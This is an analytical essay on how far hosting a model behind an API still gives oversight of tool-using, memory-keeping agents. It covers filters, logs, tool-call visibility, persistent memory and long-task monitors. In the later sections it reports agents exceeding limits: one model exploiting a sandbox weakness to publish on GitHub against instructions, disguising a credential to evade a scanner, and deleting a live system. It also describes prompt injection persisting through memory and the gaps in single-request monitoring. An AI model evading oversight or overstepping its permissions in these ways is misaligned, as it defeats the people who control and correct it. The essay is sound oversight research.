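# How far control of the API still gives oversight of AI agents that use tools and keep memory

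## What did keeping a model behind an API let its developer control?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its abilities come from its weights, billions of numbers set during training and stored in a file. The company that trained the model, its developer, can publish that file as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can run. Or the developer can keep the file on a server and take requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* observes that developers have largely restricted access to their most capable recent models. The company whose servers run a model is its host, which may be the developer or a cloud company.

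Every use of a hosted model passes through its API, so the company running the API can in principle monitor all of that use and stop any of it. This idea, called the API chokepoint, developed when models did little more than answer prompts with text. Companies now also use models as agents, which run commands, operate computers and take many steps without a person approving each one. How much oversight the developer keeps over agents depends on what the API let it control to begin with.

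### What a request contains

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the company's Claude models, opens with an example of a simple request. The customer's program specifies a model, a maximum length for the answer and a list of messages, which here contains only a two-word greeting. Each message has a role, either "user" for what the person wrote or "assistant" for what the model wrote. The customer can also add a system prompt, which holds standing instructions. The response contains Claude's greeting, the reason the model stopped, and a count of tokens (12 in and 6 out), the word fragments by which companies measure and bill text. If Claude declines to answer, the response also includes the category of policy behind the refusal.

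Anthropic's API is stateless by default, meaning that the server does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. The customer's program sends the whole history again each time, so a filter that reads one request covers everything the model is given, which makes the conversation easier to police. But the customer supplies that history, and Anthropic lets customers write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. A request can therefore contain answers that Claude never gave, and the host has no assurance that the conversation happened as shown.

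None of this traffic reaches the developer of a downloaded model. The user needs no account, leaves no log on anyone else's server, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. OpenAI (2024) said in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked about the risks of open weights, that a malicious user who holds the weights can often remove the safeguards.

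### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. It is a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer wants to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop the user from getting around the limits by modifying the system or building a copy of it.

The developer can limit harmful use through what Shevlane calls use controls. Some are built into the software, such as training that steers a model away from dangerous answers, and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnostic tool. These controls do little if users can undo them, so the theory also calls for preventing users from doing so. People who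 hold the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had trained it to avoid. If they also have the training code and data, they can repeat the training without the safety measures.

Shevlane argues that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and share and a tool that they can use. An API lets a developer offer use of the tool without giving away the information, which Shevlane compares to issuing a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Developers can't get the same control by publishing only part of the information, because users learn either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would often be offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online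 had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies, while everyone else couldn't generate replies at all.

His main example is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI offered through an API from June 2020. Approved users could query it, and outside companies could build applications on it if OpenAI agreed. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case (social media posts). It was wary of open-ended chatbots, but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass. Its builder could insert each user's question into a template of worked examples, including a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election, and GPT-3 would tend to follow the pattern. OpenAI could read the prompts sent to the API, so it could in theory notice if the builder later expanded the chatbot beyond its promised use.

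Developers can use encrypted weights or licence keys to build some of these limits into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane thought this would be difficult, because developers have less control over how people use software on their own computers. Developers also cannot directly monitor that use.

In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of publishing them, and only the third concerned safety. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, the models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, since a company cannot adjust access to a model it has already published.

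### The powers that came with the API

Keeping a model behind an API let its developer check who its customers were. OpenAI began in 2020 with a private beta for approved customers and approved uses. Now, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business registration documents, or for a physical government identity card and a selfie, before it opens certain models and features. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have. These checks don't cover end users, and many customers run products with thousands of them. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that these customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. If a customer leaves it out, the developer may know which company is paying but nothing about the end user.

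The developer could also set terms of use and inspect an application before it went live. In its early production reviews, OpenAI asked how open-ended and how risky each application was, who would use it, and what the applicant planned to do about misuse. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a study of machine-written propaganda, suggested a stricter rule under which developers could forbid customers to build products that let other people type whatever they like into the model. The study also noted that such rules work only while no freely released model is as good and as easy to use.

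A developer can also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. A classifier, a second and usually smaller model, can score each request for risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back an answer from a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the user sees no text. This is real-time monitoring, which can block an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI also tracks how often a customer's requests score as high-risk. A customer who repeatedly sends such requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. This second kind of monitoring works after the fact, because OpenAI has already sent earlier answers by the time the count is high enough and can only prevent later ones.

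After-the-fact monitoring needs logs. By default, as OpenAI's *Your data* sets out, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and longer where the law or the prevention of harm demands it. The logs may hold prompts, answers and the classifiers' scores. (Some approved customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the host does not keep prompts and answers once it has processed a request.)

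Limits on the rate and volume of requests slowed spam and made it harder to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's answers at first, because it thought propagandists would want long articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger.

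A developer that hosts its model behind an API can change it for every user at once. The developer can replace the weights with a better-behaved version or remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous, and users have no copies of the old version.

As a last resort, the developer can withdraw access. OpenAI can block a single safety identifier or a whole organisation. If suspicious hacking activity passes a set threshold and the organisation has not distinguished between its end users, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation's access to certain models. The best-known use of this power came in early 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that had been using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told the US government that it could not have done this with published weights, because the hackers would have run the model on their own hardware and never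 dealt with the company. That is hard to dispute, but the disruption may not have stopped the hackers, since a group that loses one supplier can look for another.

### Incomplete control, and too much of it

Control through an API was never complete. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had built its defences around political disinformation and malware, but much of the misuse it found was of other kinds, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. This can be read as a success, because a developer that had published the weights would have learned far less about the misuse. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how many actors it had missed, and asked what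 kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in November 2021, saying that new safety features, including a free content filter, had made this possible (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Soon anyone in a supported country could sign up quickly. OpenAI had relied on choosing customers in advance, and now relied more on monitoring to identify customers who misused the API.

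Other critics thought the developer had too much control. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in 2019, the digital-rights group EFF objected that the decision shut out independent researchers while powerful actors could recreate the model. That complaint also applies to models kept behind an API. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* draws on interviews with researchers about the access their work required, and reports that a lack of suitable access frequently limits research. It proposes a special "research API" that would give outsiders deeper access.

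Shevlane took the objection about power seriously and gave two replies. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children, so the developer need not decide alone. The second is that giving everyone a model does not give everyone power, because each user is free to use it but has no say in how others do. He adds that many AI tools mostly strengthen people who already have power. An employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system on the boss. The second reply is a fair correction to loose talk about democratisation. The first depends on someone outside the company actually setting and enforcing such rules. Otherwise, the company that profits from access also decides who gets it.

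### From answers to actions

OpenAI described its 2020 API as "text in, text out". A model can now also produce a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. *Create a model response*, the technical reference for OpenAI's current API, lists calls to code that the customer wrote and to built-in tools such as web search. A model operating a computer can also request a click at given screen coordinates, typing, or a screenshot.

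A model's tool calls are carried out by the harness, the software around the model that also builds its requests and manages its memory. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a faulty program. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns a call to open a file, and the harness opens it and sends back the contents in a new request. The model then returns an edit, followed by a command to run the tests, and the loop continues until it returns a message that the work is finished. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, taking many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The deployer is the organisation or person who put the agent to work. The deployer can write its own harness and run it on its own machines, or rent one, such as the ready-made harness that Anthropic offers on infrastructure it manages.

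The older powers of the developer all survive in this setting, at least on paper. They added up to oversight, though, only under conditions that a text-answering model came close to meeting:

1. The harmful content is visible in one exchange. A filter can recognise an advertisement for a quack medicine because the whole offence is there in the text.
2. A person stands between the answer and any act. Someone has to send the email or run the code, and can think better of it. OpenAI made this partly a rule, listing a "human in the loop" among the features that made an application safer.
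3. The developer knows who is asking. Otherwise a ban falls on the wrong people, or the right person comes back under another name.
4. One model does the whole job, so that one developer can see all of it.
5. Someone keeps records, without which nobody can find later what a filter missed at the time.

None of these five assumptions held perfectly even for GPT-3. An agent can weaken all of them, though not necessarily equally. A deployer with a verified identity and full logs may still run an agent that acts faster than anyone can read the logs. The following questions examine each assumption in turn, starting with what the host can see once the model's output is an action.

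## What does the host see when a model acts through tools?

An agent's harness carries out each tool call the model returns and sends the result back in a new request, until the model finishes or refuses. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out a version in which the request describes each tool and the inputs it accepts, and a tool call names one of those tools and fills in the inputs.

OpenAI's *Function calling* uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the input. The customer's program looks up the temperature and sends back 25 degrees, and the model puts that into a sentence. This takes two requests, and OpenAI sees everything except the lookup itself.

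The host therefore has each tool call before anyone acts on it. If a filter catches a call to delete a database, the host can withhold the call, and the harness has nothing to carry out. The host usually gets the result as well, along with the history of the job, unless the harness has shortened it. (OpenAI also lets customers point to a stored response instead of resending everything, in which case OpenAI already holds the history.)

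How much of a tool the host sees depends on who runs it. When a customer runs the tool, Claude receives the customer's description of it and whatever result the customer sends back, but never the code.

### Who runs the tools

In most cases the deployer runs the tools. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of its tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. Anthropic has written standard descriptions for a few common tools, such as one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system), and has trained Claude to use them. The customer's software still runs the commands.

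*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeGen, an agent that the Brazilian software company Zup built for its own programmers. When a programmer gives it a task, CodeGen sends the model its standing instructions, the conversation history, the list of tools, and details of the programmer's machine, including the operating system, project structure and recent history of code changes. The model's host therefore learns a good deal about the workspace. But every tool runs on the programmer's own machine, and Zup keeps the full record of tool calls, model responses and state changes. Programmers can also choose a mode that requires their approval for edits and shell commands, and this approval also takes place on Zup's side.

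Users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keep even more of the system under their own control. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user runs the gateway that connects the agent to WhatsApp, Slack and other channels. The gateway also manages the tools and stored sessions. If the user connects OpenClaw to a hosted model, the model's host sees only what OpenClaw puts into each request.

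Other tools, such as Anthropic's tools for web search, fetching web pages and running code, run on the host's servers. Once the customer switches a tool on, Anthropic's servers may run several searches or commands in a row, feeding each result to the model, before the customer gets an answer. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* specifies a container, a sealed-off Linux environment with 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. Anthropic has the real output rather than a customer's account of it, and it decides what the code can reach. Code inside the container cannot connect to a company's own server, so the model can't use it to repair one.

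OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a mix of the two. The model writes a small program, OpenAI runs it, and the program pauses whenever it needs one of the customer's tools. The customer's software runs that tool and returns the result to OpenAI. The program can condense many results into one short answer, so the model may never receive the intermediate results, even though OpenAI's servers did. A safeguard that relies on the model noticing a problem could therefore miss one in those results, but a separate filter run by the host could still read them. OpenAI advises customers to use ordinary direct calls for actions that change something or need approval.

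A host can also run the whole agent. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness and, by default, the sandbox, an isolated environment where commands run. Anthropic's servers store the event history, the sandbox's state and the outputs. A customer can interrupt an agent or schedule it to run at set times, and each scheduled run creates a new record on Anthropic's side. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced that customers can supply their own sandbox. Commands then run on the customer's infrastructure, but the session record stays with Anthropic.

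An agent can affect outside systems even when it runs entirely on the host's servers. Anthropic makes this point about Cowork, a product in which Claude works in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. The isolation protects the user's computer from the code Claude runs, but it doesn't change what Claude can do through the access the user has granted. An agent with access to a mailbox can send an email whether it runs on the host's servers or on the user's computer.

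### Clicks and screenshots

An agent that controls a screen works from screenshots. The harness sends one to the model, which returns a click or some typing. The harness, which "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse" according to OpenAI's *Computer use*, then performs that action and takes another screenshot. The deployer usually supplies the desktop or browser, but OpenAI also offers a browser that it hosts.

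A mouse click is harder to police than a shell command, which can often be classified by a filter from its text alone. In an example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model left-clicks at position 512, 742 as it starts to open a web browser and find a picture of a cat. On another screen, the same click could confirm a payment, so the filter needs the preceding screenshot to distinguish the two.

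Several actions can also run before the host receives another screenshot. Claude may return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order before it replies. Only requests for a screenshot or a zoomed view need an image in return. For most other actions, the harness can answer "OK". Anthropic warns customers who want a person to confirm important actions to put that check before each action, because one batch can complete a multi-step operation.

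A screenshot can give the host far more than the task requires, since it shows whatever else is open. Some products limit this. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, controls a user's desktop, it keeps the terminal window out of the screenshots so that text from the session cannot feed back into the model.

Anthropic also runs classifiers on the screenshots that customers send back, to detect prompt injection: instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or image to take over the agent. If a classifier finds one, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to turn this off if it doesn't suit their use, for example because no person is watching the agent. The check protects the deployer from hostile web pages, but it doesn't detect misuse by the deployer.

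| Arrangement | Who carries out the action | What the host sees | What the host can stop | What the host misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer-run tools | The deployer's software | The tool's description, each call, and any result the deployer sends back | A call, before it leaves the API | The tool's code, its real effects, and anything that runs later without the model |
| Host-run tools | The host's servers | Each call and its actual output | A call, or a command that is still running | What the customer does with the answer |
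| Fully hosted agent | The host's harness, usually in the host's sandbox | The whole session | The whole session | Effects on outside accounts and systems |
| Screen control | Usually the deployer's software | Clicks, typing and screenshots | The next batch of actions | Events between screenshots or off the screen |

### Six requests to clear a disk

Suppose a company's server is running out of space and an employee asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent's model runs behind an API, and the company runs the harness, which provides one tool for running shell commands and another for writing files. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

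| Request | What reaches the host | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal: "The disk is 94% full. Free some space and stop it filling up again." The model returns a command that measures each folder. | Whether this is a live server or a test machine |
| 2 | The folder sizes, which show that old backups take up most of the disk. The model returns a command that lists the backups by age. | Whether the harness left anything out |
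| 3 | The list of backups. The model returns the full text of a script that deletes any file in that folder more than 30 days old. | Whether the company has other copies |
| 4 | Confirmation that the harness saved the script. The model returns a command that runs it. | Whether a person reads the script first |
| 5 | The script's report that it deleted 212 files and freed 340 GB. The model returns a command that schedules the script for 2 a.m. every night. | What the files contained, and whether the deletion really happened |
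| 6 | Confirmation of the schedule. The model returns a message that the job is done. | Every later run |

The host could have intervened at three points, by withholding the script, the command that ran it or the command that scheduled it. It had the full text of the script before the company's server did. But a filter would probably have let all three through, and rightly, because deleting old backups is routine.

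A month later, another employee moves the only copies of some signed contracts into the backup folder. The files keep their original dates, so the script deletes them that night. The script runs without the model, so the host receives no request to filter. Even if the host learned of the problem and suspended the company's account, the script would run again the next night.

The company could have scheduled the agent to run every night instead. Each run would then have begun with a new request, which the host could have refused. The model might also have noticed that the new files were contracts. But a script costs almost nothing to run, so a competent agent will often write one.

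### Does the host see more than it used to?

Tool use removes one safeguard of a text API, which is that a chatbot's user had to read the answer before acting on it. In the server example, the first deletion happens moments after the model returns the command, so a reviewer who opens the log the next morning is too late to stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible and that people can't reliably catch them by reviewing outputs alone. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape control, cites a case from December 2025. A coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

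Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common irreversible actions are. The company used Claude to rate a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

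These figures are somewhat reassuring, but the first could be too low because Claude rated the calls one at a time. The command that schedules the nightly script would probably count as reversible, since it only adds a timetable entry that anyone can remove, even though it sets up every deletion that follows.

Still, the case that the host now sees more is stronger than it first looks, because an agent usually needs the results of its actions to decide what to do next, and those results come back through the API. When GPT-3 wrote a spam email, OpenAI had the text but no way of knowing whether anyone sent it. An agent that sends email usually has to find out whether the message went through. Error messages, file names and search results come back for the same reason. If an attacker asks a chatbot for ten commands and types them into a victim's computer by hand, the host sees only the commands,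 but if the attacker gives the work to an agent, the host also receives the computer's replies.

Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, AI safety and related fields, call traffic to model providers the "single most reliable structural detection point currently available" because, they reason, a highly capable agent must send each step of its thinking through one of a few cloud companies. This only partly supports the API chokepoint, because they mean network traffic that an outsider might observe. Such traffic can show that an agent is active, but what the agent is doing is recorded in API logs that outsiders can't read. Bollinger and colleagues also expect outsiders to see less as deployers move agents from the cloud to their own machines, and they acknowledge that no confirmed incident has yet tested their methods.

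A host can receive an agent's data without being able to follow its work. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so its study had to treat each customer's tool calls in isolation. It could follow Claude Code jobs from start to finish because it wrote the harness, the software around the model. A host's view of an agent therefore depends on who built the harness as well as who runs the tools. It also depends on what shaped the request, which may include memory saved from an earlier session.

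### When results don't come back, or can't be trusted

The argument that tool use shows the host more assumes that the model needs the tool's result, which isn't always true. An older version of Anthropic's guide, *Tool use (function calling)*, described returning the result as optional, because some programs need only the model's tool call. A company might use a model to decide which department should handle a complaint, then forward the complaint without sending a result back to the model. A program that makes payments could work the same way.

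The nightly script is a more serious gap because code the agent wrote keeps running after the agent has stopped. The host may have every line of that code and still not know what happened when it ran. Such cases are probably not rare, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and most software is meant to run without its author.

Even when results do return, the deployer controls them. For example, a deployer could describe a tool as sending a newsletter to subscribers, but connect it to a list of stolen addresses and report after each call that the newsletter went out. The model and the host would both see an ordinary mailing, since neither has the tool's code. A deployer could also pass off a real attack as an exercise by returning results that make the target look like a test machine. Honest deployers can mislead the host too, for instance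 when a harness cuts a long error message to its first few lines.

Models also make mistakes when they use tools. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which models invented tools or misrepresented what tools had returned. In these cases the host can compare the agent's final summary with the result the harness sent, which a user who reads only the summary cannot do.

Even with accurate results, the host would still have to work out whether the agent had permission to act. An intruder may stop a victim from recovering by running the same command that an administrator uses to clear out old backups. The deployer may say in the request that it owns the server, but the request alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic ran into this problem in its study. The group of actions that Claude rated riskiest, at 6.0 out of 10, consisted of building hidden ways to steal API keys, the secret codes that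 give programs access to a service, and disguising them as normal features. These actions look like crimes, but Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests. It also couldn't tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person reviewed an agent's actions at a later stage.

Blocking all requests of this kind would shut out professional security testers, while allowing them all would mean trusting whatever each customer says. A better filter won't settle many of these cases, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to decide. Checking who the customer is and what work it has permission to do would probably help more.

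## What do persistent memory and long tasks hide from a check on single requests?

The agent that cleared the disk needed only six requests, and each could include the full history of the job. When an agent works for many hours or returns to a job days later, the full history no longer fits in one request, so the harness has to select which parts to carry forward. A filter that checks each request on its own (single-request monitoring) receives only those parts.

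### How agents keep information

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, including the instructions, the conversation and the tool results. The host can read all of this text. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares the window to a person's working memory. Models recall facts from the middle of a long text less reliably than facts near either end, so a model may overlook an instruction that the host can see.

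When the context window fills up, the harness can replace the oldest steps with a summary. If the job continues, the harness later summarises that summary, and rare details disappear. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day. After a week, its history has been summarised at least three times, and an instruction from the first day never to call the company's live database directly may have vanished. The example is illustrative, but Du adds that users of chatbots and coding assistants have reported similar failures. Neither the model nor a filter can detect a breach of a rule that the request no longer contains.

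Agents can also save information outside the context window, in files or databases, and read it in a later session. This persistent memory may hold records of events, general facts such as a user's preferred date format, or working code that the agent can run again. The deployer usually stores this memory and can read and edit all of it, but the host sees an entry only when the harness includes it in a request. Some harnesses save and retrieve entries by fixed rules, while others leave this to the model, which does it through tool calls that the host can read.

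The host can also keep the history itself, as OpenAI does when a customer points to a stored response. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, by Mozilla AI, describes a less familiar arrangement in which the customer keeps the history but can't read it. OpenAI condenses a long conversation into an encrypted item, which the customer stores and sends back with a later request. Mozilla AI, which is building its own software for managing models, objects that customers can't inspect the item or move it to another company's model. The host probably gains some control, because customers can't easily rewrite a summary they can't read, but customers lose some because they can't check what the summary left out.

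Deployers have good reasons to give agents memory despite these problems. In a test Du cites, agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks spread over several linked sessions, compared with about 45% for agents that relied on a long context window alone.

### What the host sees of a memory

Du writes the agent's loop as two formulas, which in slightly simplified form are:

*action* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

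*new M* = U(*M*, *x*, *action*, *result*)

Here *x* is the new input, such as a message or a tool result, *g* is the goal, and *M* is everything in memory. R retrieves the entries relevant to *x*, the model π produces the next action, and U then updates the memory. When the model runs behind an API, the host receives *x*, *g* and the retrieved entries. The full memory and the software that searches and updates it may stay with the deployer.

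One strength of controlling the API is that a saved note can't influence a hosted model unless the host receives it through the API. But the host may not learn who wrote the note, when they wrote it, or which other notes the memory search left out.

Suppose a retailer's agent handles customer data and keeps its notes in a file on the retailer's server. On Monday, a manager tells the agent that it may send an outside analytics firm a sample of 50 invented customer records. The agent sends the sample and saves the note "export approved". On Thursday, another employee asks the agent to send the same firm "the customer data it needs". The harness finds Monday's note and adds it to the request, and the model returns a call that uploads the records of 80,000 real customers.

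The host can see that a large export is about to happen and could withhold the call. But the request contains an apparent reason to allow the export, and nothing in the request shows that the manager approved only the invented sample.

In this case, the host received the missing fact, because the manager's message passed through its API on Monday. A filter that judges only Thursday's request doesn't take that message into account. An investigator could find the mistake later if the host had kept Monday's logs and could link the two requests to the same agent, but Anthropic can't reliably make that link for its public API. Detecting misuse spread over many sessions and accounts is even harder.

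An employee could also have typed the note into the file by hand on Tuesday, without the host's knowledge. Or the manager could have approved the full export on Monday and withdrawn the approval on Wednesday, in a second note that Thursday's search didn't return. In all these cases, Thursday's request could be word for word the same as if the manager had approved the full export and never withdrawn the approval, so no filter that reads only the request could tell them apart. The retailer could tell them apart if its harness recorded the author, date and scope of each note. Alternatively, it could require the manager to confirm any export of real data.

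A saved note can mislead the host without anyone lying. The Monday note was accurate when the agent wrote it, and became misleading only when the harness separated it from the conversation that explained it.

Memory can also carry false or hostile instructions into later sessions. An agent might read a web page that contains a prompt injection and save the planted instruction as an established fact. The agent may then act on that note in later sessions without reopening the page. A filter for planted instructions has its best chance of catching this one in the first session, when the request includes the page itself. After that, the instruction looks like one of the agent's own notes. Du warns that one bad entry can affect many later steps, because what the agent reads affects its actions, which in turn affect what it saves next.

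### How much agents save

How much an agent writes to memory can vary considerably between models. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory database and a way to message the operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its final note from one cycle became the input to the next.

Grok 4 used its memory tools least, averaging 16.0 operations per run and 5.7 entries at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 used them most, averaging 38.7 operations and 31.7 entries. GPT-5 wrote the most text to memory, about 22,800 characters per run, which gives a reviewer several pages to read in addition to the agent's other output.

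Eighteen runs are too few to establish any model's habits. The instructions also told the agents about the database, so it isn't surprising that they used it. The agents received their full message history in every cycle, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved with only their notes.

One run with Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a small example of saved notes taking priority. The agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading the description of itself that it had saved earlier.

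Szeider could follow all of this because the test software logged every tool call and memory change. A similar log would also settle the retailer's case, but the retailer would have to keep it, because the host wouldn't have one.

### When the work outgrows the reviewer

Long tasks can hide things even within a single session. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

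*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take to do them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) puts that version's horizon at 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

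These numbers also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

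METR published its newest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful.

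Critics think the horizons exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Marcus points out that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than the tests, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's figures support this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, the agents' 50% horizon was probably under four hours. But both rates had risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

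This disagreement matters less for oversight than it might seem, because an agent that fails at a day-long task can still take a day's worth of actions, and someone has to check those too. METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent might therefore finish a person's day of work in two hours, and a reviewer would have to check all of it.

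According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. At that rate, a researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, but other deployers may follow.

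Bollinger and colleagues found that operators review outputs less critically once agents prove useful, and lose track of the actions that have accumulated. A second model can do some of the reviewing, but the full record of a long job may not fit in its context window.

Careful review can be slow. METR's evaluation of a single model involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day in theory. Software and people flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people then check those. With repairs and restarts, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

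### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when the company's own staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, it behaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get past them. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer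 recognised it.

OpenAI concludes that checking individual actions is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would approve. This is a good argument against scanners that examine one action at a time, but it applies less directly to single-request monitoring, because a request can contain much of what came before. In the credential case, the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A filter that read those messages alongside the action might well have caught the attempt, but it would be less likely to do so if the harness had summarised the messages or left them out.

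The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better.

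To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the detection rate, or the false alarm rate. The replays were inexact, since the model might not repeat the same behaviour. They also came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little information about kinds of misbehaviour it had not yet seen.

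"Low severity" is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. Luckily, the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI also reports observing no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though it might not have seen any that the monitor missed.

The monitor leaves the final decision to the user, which makes sense when the user is an employee who wants the model to follow the rules. A user who wanted the model to break them could tell it to continue. OpenAI could also record the whole sequence of steps, because it ran the model for its own staff on its own systems. When an outside customer runs the harness and keeps the memory, the host would have to reconstruct that sequence from separate requests and might never receive some of the steps.

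## Can misuse spread over many sessions and accounts be detected?

OpenAI's monitor for long tasks follows one agent through one session, on systems that OpenAI runs. An outside customer who wants to hide their purpose can start a new session or open another account.

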